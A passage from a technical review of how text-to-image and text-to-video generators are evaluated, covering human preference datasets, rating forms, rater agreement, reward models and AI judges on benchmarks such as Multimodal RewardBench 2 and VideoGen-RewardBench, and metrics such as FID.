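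| HPD v2 | 57 contractors without art training, 37 of them aged 25 to 35 | Users' prompts rewritten by ChatGPT, plus photo captions | Training data from four generators, plus everyday photographs |
| RichHF-18K | 27 trained annotators | A subset of Pick-a-Pic's | Mostly photorealistic ones from Pick-a-Pic |
| MHP | Crowd workers who agreed with the majority | Balanced over seven subjects, partly written by GPT-4 | 35% from the in-house generator of Kuaishou, the authors' company |

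These biases affect later work because researchers keep using the data. *FestDPO* (2026) applies preference training to generators that need only a few denoising steps. It uses the second release of Pick-a-Pic, which has 851,293 pairs, with images from the same Stable Diffusion family. Choices between those images may be of little use for judging the smaller faults of newer generators.

### How the rating form changes the result

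*Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares four rating forms on the same images to find out how much the form matters. On all four, raters judged how well an image matched its prompt, not how attractive it was. On the first form, they gave a single grade. On the second, they went through the prompt word by word and marked what the image had got right. On the third, they answered yes-or-no questions that a language model had written from the prompt. On the fourth, they saw two images side by side and chose the better match or "unsure". The study covered four generators and 2,000 prompts, and collected about 108,000 ratings.

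Both the prompts and the rating form affected the ranking of the generators. Half of the prompts came from existing datasets, and SDXL had the highest average for these on all three forms that rate one image at a time. The other half tested particular skills, such as counting or writing text, and Muse came first for these on all three forms. Which generator came last on the prompts from existing datasets depended on the form. Imagen was last when raters gave each image a single grade, with 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.67 for Stable Diffusion 1.5. Stable Diffusion 1.5 was last when raters answered yes-or-no questions, with 0.76 compared with Imagen's 0.84.

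Some of these differences were too small to trust. SDXL had the highest average score on the existing prompts, but its lead over Muse was not significant when Wiles and colleagues tested it at a threshold of 0.001.

Agreement between raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, ranged from 0.66 to 0.82 for word marking, from 0.57 to 0.75 for the questions, and from 0.36 to 0.78 for single grades. Side-by-side choices had the lowest average agreement, at 0.45 on the existing prompts and 0.49 on the skill prompts, even though researchers often choose pairwise comparison on the grounds that it is easier for raters. The forms measure different things. Two raters can agree that both images match the prompt fairly well and still disagree about which matches better. Easy cases, in which everyone sees that an image is bad, also raise agreement on single-image forms, while a comparison between two good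 images depends entirely on small differences.

Detailed forms have their own problems. One prompt asked for a scene without cars, and the language model wrote a question about whether there were cars. Raters who marked words gave all four generators full marks, but three of the generators scored only 0.5 on the questions. Raters generally agreed well with each other on the question form, so high agreement does not guarantee that a question is right.

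Wiles and colleagues also dropped prompts on which raters often disagreed, such as "a futuristic sculpture" or a request for a bottle of Irn-Bru, a Scottish soft drink that many raters would not recognise. This left 1,256 of the 2,000 prompts. On the skill prompts among them, all four forms ranked the generators the same way. The forms still differed on single pairs, and the ratings of individual images predicted the side-by-side winner only about 70% of the time. Dropping disputed prompts makes sense in a test of accuracy, but it would remove much of what a test of taste should measure.

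### What training does to raters of video

Human evaluation of video generators used to be lax. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Human Evaluation Protocol for Text-to-Video Models*, surveyed 89 papers on video generators and found that 44 used no human ratings. In most of the others, the authors recruited the raters themselves, but only eight papers reported training these raters and only two checked whether raters agreed. Many collected ratings on fewer than 100 samples per generator.

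To measure the effect of training, the team then generated videos with five systems and tested three groups of raters on 200 pairs. One group consisted of "Masters", experienced workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The team called them professionals, although they were not experts in film or video. The other two groups were laboratory recruits, one trained and one untrained. The Turk workers and the trained recruits received detailed definitions and worked examples of what to look for, such as whether a background stays the same. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, first for the Turk workers among themselves and then for mixed groups.

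| Question | Turk workers only | With untrained recruits | With trained recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video quality | 0.451 | 0.185 | 0.411 |
| Consistency over time | 0.369 | 0.131 | 0.340 |
| Motion | 0.249 | 0.088 | 0.338 |
| Match to the prompt | 0.366 | 0.069 | 0.327 |
| Ethics | 0.177 | −0.057 | 0.100 |
| Personal preference | 0.297 | 0.167 | 0.281 |

Training brought the recruits' answers close to those of the Turk workers on most questions. It also led them to rank the five generators the same way as the Turk workers, which untrained recruits did not do. This is useful for a laboratory with little money, because instructions cost less than a crowd of paid workers.

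However, the Turk workers and the trained recruits had studied the same definitions and examples, so some of their agreement must come from the shared instructions. That is fine for flicker, where raters should apply one definition, but less clearly good for personal preference, which has no right answer. Among the recruits alone, agreement on personal preference rose from 0.195 to 0.284 after training. They may have learned to look more carefully, or learned what the researchers considered important. Even after training, agreement was modest and far below what Wiles and colleagues found for most ratings of single images.

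The video study also used a better formula for ties than counting each as half a win. The Rao-Kupper model extends Bradley-Terry with a parameter $\theta$ for how readily people declare a tie. If generators $i$ and $j$ have strengths $p_i$ and $p_j$, then

$$P(i\text{ wins})=\frac{p_i}{p_i+\theta p_j},\qquad P(\text{tie})=1-P(i\text{ wins})-P(j\text{ wins})$$

With $\theta=1$ there are no ties and the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model. With $\theta=2$, two equal generators each win a third of the comparisons and tie in the remaining third. If one generator is four times as strong as the other, it wins 67% of the comparisons, ties 22% and loses 11%. Ties are most common between generators of similar strength, so a tie is evidence that two generators are close in strength.

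Fitting strengths also reduces the number of comparisons raters need to make. Zhang, Ma and colleagues started with 200 pairs that had nearly equal automatic scores, then added comparisons in batches and refitted the model after each batch. They skipped pairs of generators that were already far apart in strength, and stopped once the ranking had stayed the same for several batches. Each rater judged 1,068 pairs on average instead of 2,000, and the final ranking was the same. Most of the skipped comparisons involved Gen2, a commercial system far ahead of the rest, so its rank was secure but its score was less precise.

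### Public voting

Public arenas rely on volunteers, as Pick-a-Pic does, and constantly update their set of generators. They hide the generators' names so that fame doesn't sway votes, although regular visitors may recognise a generator's typical style. Each arena fits its ratings to all the votes at once, so it can use shared opponents to compare two generators that were never paired directly.

The largest collection of human votes comparing images comes from Arena, the company that runs the LMArena leaderboards. In *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Arena, used about 5 million of its votes to train a reward model. The votes date from 16 April 2025 to 7 June 2026 and cover more than 100 generators. HPD v2, by comparison, drew its training images from four generators and a set of photographs.

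Even with millions of votes, close ratings are hard to separate. On 4 September 2026, the generator nano-banana-2 was rated 1261 ± 5 and seedream-5.0-pro 1258 ± 4. A 3-point lead means winning 50.4% of the votes. Telling that apart from an even split with 95% confidence would take about 50,000 direct votes between the two, compared with about 1,200 for a 20-point lead. The votes therefore had not settled which generator people preferred, although a leaderboard has to list one above the other.

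Before training their reward model, Ban and colleagues removed careless voters and low-quality prompts. Random clicking by careless voters pulls all the ratings closer together but does little damage to the ranking. If generator A would win 70% of careful votes, and one vote in five is a random click, A's win rate falls to 66% and its lead shrinks from 147 to 115 Elo points, but it still comes first. Votes from people who recognise a generator and want it to win are more harmful, because they can change the order and may look just like sincere votes.

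The public also chooses Arena's prompts. Users ask for edits to existing images, type very short prompts, mention obscure names and write in many languages. Ban and colleagues removed all of these when they needed clean prompts for training a generator. Among the 10,000 prompts they kept, a language model classed only 3,140 as strict, meaning the user would not want additions. One such prompt asks for a pixel-art spaceship "with no background". Another 2,405 were open, like "cat in red moccasins", which leaves a generator free to invent most of the scene. Two of the paper's authors labelled 400 prompts themselves, and they agreed with the model about whether a prompt was strict in 89.5% of cases.

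Votes on an open prompt, such as one for a cat in red moccasins, mostly reflect taste, because almost any picture of the subject is correct. This fits the team's view that votes measure general appeal well but reveal little about rarer requirements, such as including every object on a long list. If a missing object decides only one vote in twenty, a generator that often omits objects can still do well as long as its pictures look good.

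Voting on video can follow the same design, but visitors need more patience. They can vote before either clip ends, in which case a fault in the last second has no effect. Clips also differ in size, and a larger one may look better for that reason alone. Zhang, Ma and colleagues showed all videos at the same height in their study with recruited raters, and a voting site could do the same.

### When raters disagree

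HPD v2 has ten rankings per test prompt, which show when people disagree. Wu and colleagues found that raters agreed on 93.1% of comparisons between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and GLIDE, a much weaker generator, but only 65.2% of those between Stable Diffusion 2.0 and its predecessor, version 1.4. If every pair of images divided the raters in the same proportion, the first figure would mean a split of about 96 to 4, and the second about 78 to 22. The same raters can look reliable or unreliable depending on which generators they compare. As the leading generators become more similar in quality, agreement should fall even if raters are equally careful.

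Low agreement can have two causes. If ten people split five to five over a pair of images, all ten may be nearly indifferent, or five may love minimal designs and the other five ornate ones. If they are indifferent, it hardly matters which image a generator produces. If their tastes differ, either image will leave half of them unhappy, and the best solution is to give the two groups different images. To distinguish these cases, researchers need the same people to choose over many pairs, to see whether those who prefer the minimal image once do so again.

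Averaging raters' judgements removes information about how their preferences differ. Suppose that 60% of people prefer photographs and 40% prefer paintings. If three random raters compare a photograph with a painting and the majority decides, about 65% of the labels will favour photographs. A reward model trained on these labels learns to prefer photographs, and a generator that maximises its score may then produce only photographs, which serves only the larger group. This can happen even though each label fairly summarises three opinions.

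Pick-a-Pic keeps an anonymous identifier for each user, so it can be used to test personalised rewards. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) selects the 631 users with the most pairs and fits a separate reward to each, holding back 50 pairs per user for testing. With 50 pairs, an accuracy of 70% for one user has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points, which is too wide to tell reliably which users' taste the method has captured. The average over all 631 users is much more precise, but it covers only the most active users, and personalisation is probably harder for someone who has made ten choices.

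Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, argue that Pick-a-Pic is a poor test of personal taste because its creators wanted to capture general preferences. Two images made from the same detailed prompt often differ mainly in quality, and most people prefer the better one. Their benchmark, PIGBench, starts from simple, open-ended prompts. A language model expanded each prompt into four versions with different styles and content, and an image generator produced an image from each version. People then ranked the four images by personal preference. The benchmark has 100 sets of four images and records from 75 users, who each ranked 5 to 15 sets.

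PickScore, which ranks images the same way for everyone, predicted only about 52% of the choices in PIGBench. Lee and colleagues had removed the sets on which they expected people to agree, so this figure does not show how useful general reward models are across all images. PIGBench tests whether a method can learn a person's taste when tastes differ, but it cannot show how often they differ.

Developers could also model the preferences of groups, as a compromise between one average and a separate model for everyone. Lee and colleagues mention a method for steering a language model's output towards the preferences of a particular group. Modelling groups requires less data from each person, but someone has to recruit enough members of each group. For example, HPD v2 records its raters' ages, but only seven of the 57 were 35 or older, which is too few to show what older people like.

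### When both images are bad

Even when everyone agrees, the winning image may not be good. Liang and colleagues found that only about 10% of Pick-a-Pic's images were free of artifacts and implausible details. If the flawed images were distributed at random, both images would be flawed in about 81% of pairs. The user still picks one or calls a tie, and the label does not show that both are flawed. PickScore, which was trained on such choices, had a correlation of only 0.01 with raters' plausibility grades in RichHF-18K and 0.35 with their grades for matching the prompt.

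*When Preference Labels Fall Short* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2026) objects to preference data mainly because it only ranks images against each other. The paper shows winning images from Pick-a-Pic with distorted details and unnatural colours, and argues that a generator trained on such pairs learns to favour the less flawed image without learning what a good one looks like. More votes of the same kind would not help, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so a generator can gain 200 points against its rivals while all of them remain far from what users would accept.

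Adding real photographs to the comparison gives the scale a reference point. HPD v2 included some, but *HPSv3* (2025) criticises them as too low in quality to serve as an upper limit. Its own dataset adds 57,759 better photographs, along with images from newer generators and choices by users of the commercial generator Midjourney. The team scored photographs with an aesthetics program and kept the top 10% in each category, so the upper limit depends partly on that program's scoring.

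Chen, Deng and colleagues go further and use no human choices. They start with professional photographs from the HPSv3 dataset, use a detection program to find the most eye-catching region of each, and have an older image generator redraw that region. They treat the original as the preferred image and the altered copy as the rejected one. Training two versions of Stable Diffusion on 512 such pairs gave results comparable to training on ordinary preference data. They measured this mainly with automatic scores, so it is less certain that people would see the same improvement.

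People also don't always want a photograph. In HPD v2, raters agreed with each other on only 67.3% of comparisons between a real photograph and an image by DALL-E 2, a generator from 2022. If the photographs had been obviously better, agreement would have been close to 100%. Kirstain and colleagues say that people mostly use image generators for fictional scenes, which can't be photographed. For a dragon or a city on Mars, the best available reference may be a skilled illustrator's picture.

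## Testing reward models and AI judges on human choices

Researchers can test a reward model or AI judge on choices people have already made between pairs of outputs. They give it each prompt and both outputs, hide the human choice, and calculate its pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which it prefers the output people chose.

Most reward models score each output separately, and the higher score counts as the choice. Many AI judges instead compare both outputs together and write "A" or "B". *MSRL* (2026), a paper on training multimodal evaluators, calls these approaches discriminative and generative. The order of the outputs can influence a judge that sees both, but not a model that scores them separately, so the two approaches should be tested differently.

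### Reward models on each other's data

Each of the main datasets of human choices between images has its own reward model: ImageReward was trained on ImageRewardDB, HPS v2 on HPD v2, PickScore on Pick-a-Pic, and MPS on MHP. Liu and colleagues compare how accurate these models are on each other's data in their survey of diffusion alignment. The table gives pairwise accuracy in per cent, with each model's result on its own dataset in bold. CLIP score, included for comparison, measures how well an image fits a caption and uses no preference data.

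| Evaluator | ImageRewardDB | HPD v2 | MHP | Pick-a-Pic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 54.3 | 71.2 | 63.7 | 60.8 |
| ImageReward | **65.1** | 70.6 | 67.5 | 61.1 |
| HPS v2 | 65.7 | **83.3** | 65.5 | 67.4 |
| PickScore | 62.9 | 79.8 | 69.5 | **70.5** |
| MPS | 67.5 | 83.5 | **74.2** | – |

HPS v2's accuracy falls from 83.3% on HPD v2 to 67.4% on Pick-a-Pic. Part of this drop comes from the datasets, since CLIP score also falls, from 71.2% to 60.8%. The lead over CLIP score is therefore a fairer measure of what a model has learned about preferences. HPS v2 leads by 12.1 points on its own data and 6.6 on Pick-a-Pic. ImageReward loses more of its lead, which shrinks from 10.8 points on its own data to 0.3 on Pick-a-Pic, and it is slightly behind CLIP score on HPD v2. PickScore keeps most of its lead, which is 9.7 points on its own data and 8.6 on both ImageRewardDB and HPD v2.

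Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models specialise in the data they learned from. Their results support this only in part, because MPS slightly beats HPS v2 on HPD v2, and HPS v2 slightly beats ImageReward on ImageRewardDB. Still, a high score on a model's own dataset partly reflects the habits of one group of raters. ImageRewardDB's annotators, for instance, were told to put fidelity above matching the prompt, and a model that learned this rule would make mistakes on a dataset whose raters did the opposite. Developers should therefore test a reward model on choices made by people like their own users, between images from generators like their own.

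### How Multimodal RewardBench 2 works

A better test uses choices that none of the evaluators learned from. *Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2026) is one such test, with 1,000 pairs for each of four tasks: generating images from text, editing images, producing answers that mix text and pictures (such as illustrated stories), and solving visual reasoning problems. The team released it in December 2025 and revised it a month later.

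The prompts come from 21 sources, and between 7 and 11 recent models answered each one. For the three generation tasks, nine AI judges then compared the answers in pairs. Each judge saw every pair in both orders, giving 18 verdicts per pair. The team discarded a pair as too easy if at least 90% of its verdicts (17 or 18) agreed.

Three professional annotators rated each remaining pair on a seven-point scale, without knowing which model had produced which answer. The team dropped a pair if its ratings were more than four points apart, their average was close to the middle of the scale, or the majority called a tie. This left about half of the roughly 5,900 annotated pairs, on which annotators agreed with each other 95.6% of the time.

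The reasoning problems have correct answers, so annotators checked each response separately. The preferred response in a pair has the right answer, and all three annotators found no major error in its reasoning. The other response has a wrong answer or seriously flawed reasoning.

### Why both orders are necessary

Hu and colleagues test each judge on every pair in both orders. A judge that always picks the first answer is then right exactly once per pair, so it scores 50%, the same as random guessing. With only one order, its score would depend on how often the preferred answer came first.

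Most judges have a milder position bias. If a judge decides a share $b$ of pairs by position and is right on a share $a$ of the others, its score is

$$(1-b)\,a+\frac{b}{2}$$

With $b=0.2$ and $a=0.85$, this gives 78%. A judge that has no position bias and is right on 78% of pairs gets the same score, so the bias can't be detected from the score alone. Test results should also include how often the judge picks the same answer in both orders.

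The second verdict on a pair adds less information than a verdict on a new pair would. Hu and colleagues count the two as independent data points, but a judge that misses a deformed hand in one order will probably miss it in the other. Calculating the margin of error from the 1,000 pairs is safer, and gives about 2.7 percentage points either way for a judge with 74% accuracy, compared with 1.9 when counting 2,000 verdicts.

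Swapping the order of two responses removes only the effect of position. In the reasoning task, some pairs had one text-only response and one that also contained images, and GPT-5 favoured the one with images in either position. It agreed with people on 88.2% of the pairs where they preferred the response with images, but on only 38.9% of those where they preferred the text-only response.

### What the judges and reward models scored

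The table gives results for a selection of the AI judges, in per cent.

| Judge | Text to image | Image editing | Mixed text and images | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 | 76.4 | 79.5 | 76.3 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 | 74.4 | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 | 75.1 | 66.6 | 70.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 | 70.5 | 56.6 | 64.6 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 | 61.5 | 51.9 | 59.7 |

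Gemini 3 Pro averages 76.3%, compared with over 90% for people. Its average is 75.2% without the reasoning problems, which have little to do with taste. GPT-4o has often been the judge in other benchmarks, but Hu and colleagues consider it no longer suitable for evaluating the best models.

Asking a judge the same question several times helps little. Taking a majority vote over nine judgements raised accuracy by about one point for the GPT and Gemini models tested and not at all for Qwen3-VL. If the errors were mostly random, voting would have removed many of them, so the judges must be repeating the same mistakes.

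The older reward models did much worse on text-to-image pairs. ImageReward scored 54.0%, HPS v2 54.7% and PickScore 58.6%, while the newer HPSv3 scored 60.2%. UnifiedReward, a reward model for images, video and visual question answering, scored 59.8%. Learning from preferences helped, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which Hu and colleagues give as the basis of both HPSv3 and UnifiedReward, scored only 50.4% when they prompted it as a judge. But the larger Qwen3-VL-32B reached 64.1% with prompting alone.

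Hu and colleagues suggest that some reward models are out of date because they were trained on images from generators of the Stable Diffusion 2.1 era and are now used to judge much better images. That is plausible, but the benchmark's pairs are also harder. PickScore's accuracy falls from 70.5% on Pick-a-Pic to 58.6% on the benchmark, but its lead over CLIP score shrinks only from 9.7 points to 7.6, because CLIP score gets just 51.0% on the benchmark. Outdated training may therefore explain only part of PickScore's drop.

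Judges also did worse when both outputs came from the same generator. On text-to-image pairs, Gemini 3 Pro agreed with people 70.4% of the time when both images came from the same generator and 79.7% when they came from different ones. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the figures were 59.1% and 71.0%. Two generators often differ in overall ability, while two images from one generator may differ only in a detail. The same-generator figures are more relevant to best-of-N selection and training, which both compare outputs of a single generator.

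Smaller specialised judges have since caught up with many larger models. *RationalRewards* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter judge that explains its reasons before it scores. It beat Gemini 2.5 Flash and came close to GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In *RubricRM*, Kan, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two 9-billion-parameter judges, one for generated images and one for edits. Each judge writes criteria for the prompt and gives them weights that add up to 1, then scores both images from 0 to 4 on every criterion and picks the one with the higher weighted total. These judges scored 72.0% on text-to-image pairs and 75.4% on editing. The editing score is half a point above Gemini 3 Pro's, a difference well within the margin of error.

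Errors in a test can also make a judge look worse than it is. Kan and colleagues' image judge scored 74.1% on GenAI-Bench, an older set of human choices that contained mismatched images and wrong labels. The same judge scored 84.5% on a verified version. Some of its apparent mistakes were therefore probably labeling errors, although checking may also have left an easier set of pairs.

### What the filtering does to the percentages

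Gemini 3 Pro's 74.4% on images may differ from its rate of agreement with people on ordinary pairs, because the test excludes easy pairs, which makes it harder, and disputed pairs, which makes it easier. Suppose a judge matches people on 98% of easy pairs, 75% of the kind kept in the test and 55% of disputed ones. If 100 ordinary pairs include 30 easy ones, 35 of the kind kept in the test and 35 disputed ones, the judge matches people on about 75. If they include 60 easy pairs and 20 of each other kind, it matches people on about 85.

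Filtering also raised the human figure. Annotators agree on 95.6% of the kept pairs partly because the team discarded many pairs on which they disagreed. If two people would agree on 95% of the kept half and 55% of the discarded half, they would agree on 75% of all annotated pairs. The judge would presumably also score lower on the discarded half, so the published figures do not show how far it is from human performance on a random sample.

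Removing the easy pairs may also have removed some of the judges' worst mistakes. The filtering came before the human annotation, so "easy" means only that the AI judges agreed. If all nine rate a glossy picture of four dogs above a plainer one with the three dogs the prompt asked for, the filter discards the pair before any person rates it. Hu and colleagues argue that nine varied judges and a 90% threshold restrict the filter to nearly trivial cases. They could check this by having people rate a sample of the discarded pairs.

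Several of the judges in the results, including GPT-5, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, were also among the nine that did the filtering, which puts them at a slight disadvantage. If GPT-5 alone picks the wrong image in both orders, only 16 of the 18 verdicts agree, so the pair stays in the test and counts against GPT-5. If Gemini 3 Pro, which took no part in the filtering, is the only judge that would get a pair wrong, all 18 verdicts agree and the pair is discarded without counting against it.

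This difference could explain some of Gemini 3 Pro's 3.9-point lead over GPT-5 on images. However, Gemini 3 Pro also leads by 9.3 points on the reasoning problems, where the team selected pairs by another method, so the filter is unlikely to explain its whole advantage.

### Choosing the best of eight

Hu and colleagues also checked whether judges with higher benchmark scores are more useful in practice. For each task, a stronger and a weaker model each produced eight answers per prompt. Seven AI judges then selected the best answer through knockout tournaments, and the team scored the selected answers with existing automatic tests. Judges that did better on the benchmark also selected better answers, with a correlation above 0.8 for every task and model. When GPT-5 selected the images, the image generator FLUX's score on a test of complex prompts rose from 73% to 79%.

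A correlation of 0.8 across only seven judges is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 0.97. The experiment also measured the outcome with an automatic score, so it did not directly test whether people would prefer the selected images.

The ranking may not carry over from selecting outputs to training a generator. *Read It Back* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used three sizes of Qwen3-VL as sources of reward for the same image generator. On Multimodal RewardBench 2's text-to-image pairs, these models score 59.4%, 60.0% and 62.0%, in order of size. After training, the generator's GenEval scores were 87.8, 88.3 and 86.8, so the most accurate judge produced the smallest gain. The comparison is loose because the reward was the probability each model assigned to the original prompt given the image, not the model's judgment of the image.

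### Visual quality, motion and prompt fidelity in video

For video, the most widely used test is VideoGen-RewardBench, from *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025). This team is separate from the survey's, and most of its members worked with Kuaishou, the company behind the video generator Kling. The test has about 26,500 pairs of videos from 12 generators. Paid annotators compared each pair on visual quality, motion and match to the prompt, and gave an overall preference.

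The team's reward model, VideoReward, scores each of the three properties separately. In earlier designs, the same clip could get different visual-quality scores with different prompts. VideoReward avoids this by computing the visual-quality and motion scores before it processes the prompt.

The table compares VideoReward with three other video reward models. The first four columns of figures exclude pairs that people called a tie, and the last two include them.

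| Property | VideoScore | LiFT | VisionReward | VideoReward | VideoReward, with ties | Random scores, with ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visual quality | 47.7 | 56.0 | 59.0 | 75.7 | 59.7 | 47.4 |
| Motion | 51.1 | 54.9 | 61.0 | 74.7 | 66.0 | 59.1 |
| Prompt fidelity | 50.3 | 55.4 | 61.2 | 72.2 | 53.8 | 37.3 |
| Overall | 50.2 | 57.3 | 67.6 | 73.6 | 61.3 | 41.9 |

VideoReward looks weakest on prompt fidelity when ties are excluded, but weakest on motion when they are included. An evaluator calls a tie when its two scores are closer than some threshold, and the researchers pick the threshold that gives the highest accuracy. With random scores, an evaluator does best on motion by calling nearly every pair a tie. This gets 59.1% right, so people probably saw no clear difference in motion in about 59% of pairs. VideoReward's 74.7% accuracy on motion without ties therefore applies only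 to the minority of pairs with a visible difference. When ties count, it beats random scores by 7 points on motion, 12 on visual quality and 17 on prompt fidelity.

An image reward model can also score the separate frames of a video. *VideoScore2* (2025) reports that ImageReward, with its scores averaged over sampled frames, agreed with human choices 60.7% of the time on prompt fidelity and 51.4% on visual quality, excluding ties. Single frames often show whether the requested objects are present, which may help explain the higher prompt fidelity result. The visual quality result was barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

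Video gives clearer evidence that reward models go out of date. VideoScore agreed with people on 71.7% of pairs in GenAI-Bench's video section, which has two-second clips from older generators, but on only 50.2% in VideoGen-RewardBench, which has newer clips. A later team measured a smaller drop, from 70.4% to 61.1%. Both teams report nearly the same accuracy for VideoReward on the newer test, so their VideoScore results may differ because of how they ran that model.

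### Predicting the winner from the generators' names

In *IsoVRBench*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) found a weakness in VideoGen-RewardBench. Its generators differ greatly in quality. Kling 1.5 wins 80.9% of its comparisons, while EasyAnimate v4 wins 16.8%. Li and colleagues therefore built a predictor that uses only the identities of the two generators that made the videos. For each pair, it picks the generator that won more often against the other in the rest of the data. It matched people's choices 77.4% of the time, compared with 73.2% for VideoReward and 77.5% for UnifiedReward-2.0, the best reward model they tested.

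A reward model could reach 77% by learning each generator's typical look, so such a score is weak evidence that it can judge a particular clip. This does not prove that reward models recognise generators and ignore the videos, because Kling 1.5's videos are usually better and a perfect judge of quality would also choose them most of the time.

Li and colleagues found some signs of this shortcut in VideoReward. On another dataset, the model overrated the two generators in its training data and underrated the two that weren't. With only four generators, that pattern would occur by chance one time in eight.

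When both outputs in a pair come from the same generator, a reward model can't predict the preferred one just from knowing which generator usually wins. Such pairs make up 57% of Multimodal RewardBench 2, but newer video tests still mostly compare different generators. *GenRM-Flow* (2026) holds out 4,800 pairs of videos from ten generators, including Kling 3.0 and Sora, after removing ties and pairs with low agreement. It also balances the data across pairs of generators, but a predictor that knows the generators' names could still do well if one generator in a pair usually wins.

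Other new tests change what people judge. For *WorldReasonBench* (2026), fifteen trained annotators graded videos from 11 generators on reasoning, consistency over time and aesthetics, which gave about 6,000 preference pairs. The annotators looked for mistakes in how a scene develops, which a general question about quality may miss. *FIRM-Video* (2026) has a much smaller test of 250 videos from existing datasets. It replaces the original labels because they followed different criteria and contained errors. The new annotators saw each complete video and the sampled frames that the reward models receive.

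### Changing one property at a time

Li and colleagues' own benchmark needs no human label for each pair. They start with a generated video and make a copy that is worse in one known way. For example, they cut a clip into six segments and put them in the wrong order, or hold some frames so that the motion stutters. They also change one detail of the prompt and generate the video again, or use 8 denoising steps instead of 50. Other pairs use a weaker generator for the second video. People checked 45 pairs of each type to confirm that the difference was visible. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which each evaluator chose the original.

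| Evaluator | Wrong order | Stuttering | Changed prompt detail | Fewer steps | Weaker generator (5B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoReward | 60.8 | 71.6 | 74.1 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 58.9 | 64.7 | 71.4 | 77.1 | 85.5 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0 | 52.6 | 54.3 | 71.7 | 76.8 | 86.7 |
| PickScore | 45.0 | 54.2 | 78.0 | 68.0 | 89.6 |
| People | 100 | 93 | 98 | 84 | 98 |

PickScore is the best of these evaluators at spotting the weaker generator, but it scores each frame separately and so cannot use frame order. UnifiedReward-2.0 can process several frames together, but it is also close to chance on the reordered clips. Across nine reward models, accuracy on VideoGen-RewardBench had a rank correlation of only 0.15 with accuracy on these clips, so the older test would not have revealed the problem.

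A low score here means that an evaluator may miss an action that runs backwards or an effect that comes before its cause. The evaluator may still rank typical videos correctly, because real generators rarely put whole segments of a clip in the wrong order.

The ranking of the reward models also depends on how ties are counted. LiFT gives only ten different scores and ties on 61% of pairs, while VisionReward ties on 21%. Li and colleagues count a tie as wrong because people can see the difference. Under this rule, VisionReward averages 58.0% and comes seventh of nine. With ties excluded, it averages 71.3% and comes second.

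Finer scores can avoid most of these ties. When the team asked Qwen3-VL-8B for a digit from 0 to 9, the model gave both videos the same digit in about half of the pairs. They then averaged the digits, weighting each by the probability the model assigned to it, and ties fell below 1%.

Giving evaluators more frames improved their accuracy on stuttering clips but, on average, made little difference on reordered ones. VideoReward's accuracy on stuttering clips rose from 57.7% with four frames to 82.3% at its best frame count. On reordered clips, its accuracy rose from 49.2% to 66.1%, but GPT-4.1's fell by 6.6 points. Across all eleven evaluators, going from four frames to the most each could handle raised accuracy on reordered clips by an average of only 1.5 points.

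## Fixed prompts and automatic scoring for images and video

In a fixed-prompt test, every generator gets the same list of prompts, a program scores the resulting images, and generators are ranked by their average score. Nobody has to look at the images, so developers can rerun the test after every change to a generator.

Chance affects these rankings because the same prompt gives a different image each time. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026), a paper on self-improving image generators, estimates that scores on the GenEval 2 benchmark with one image per prompt have a standard deviation of 1.3 points for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and 2.4 for FLUX.2 klein. The difference between two such scores has a standard deviation 1.4 times as large, so a two-point lead may be luck. Averaging four images per prompt halves the standard deviation.

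Prompt rewriting can matter far more. Many recent generators work best when a language model first expands the prompt with extra detail. In *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025), people judged 73.1% of FLUX.1-dev's images correct with short prompts and 95.3% with expanded ones. A ranking that uses expanded prompts for only some generators therefore partly measures the rewriting.

### Comparing collections of images

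Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, compares a whole collection of generated images with a collection of real ones. An image classifier called Inception turns each image into a list of numbers that describe its content. As *Human Preference Score* (2023) explains, the method then fits a multivariate normal distribution to each collection and measures the distance between the two:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\|\mu_r-\mu_g\|^2+\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

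Here $\mu$ is the mean and $\Sigma$ the covariance, for real images ($r$) and generated ones ($g$). With a single feature, FID is the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations, and lower is better. If the real images have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated ones have mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.8, FID is $0.25+0.04=0.29$.

Unlike methods that score images separately, FID penalises a lack of variety. A generator that always returns the same perfect photograph has a standard deviation of zero and gets a poor score. But the formula doesn't include the prompts, so reassigning every image to the wrong prompt leaves FID unchanged.

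FID is also a poor guide to how good images look. In *Toward Verifiable and Reproducible Human Evaluation for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023), FID ranked CogView2 first for realism, while people ranked Stable Diffusion first and CogView2 third. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) cites earlier work in which FID underrated diffusion models' pictures of faces. This is likely partly because Inception was trained on ImageNet, a set of labelled photographs with a very different mix of subjects.

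*TRIG* (2026), a paper on measuring realistic texture, reviews further problems with FID. Resizing or compressing the images changes the score, and estimating FID from a limited number of images introduces an error that differs between generators. A newer measure, CMMD, replaces Inception with CLIP, a model trained on images and captions, and uses a different distance. It still compares collections of images, so a developer can't use it to identify individual bad images.

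### Matching an image to its prompt

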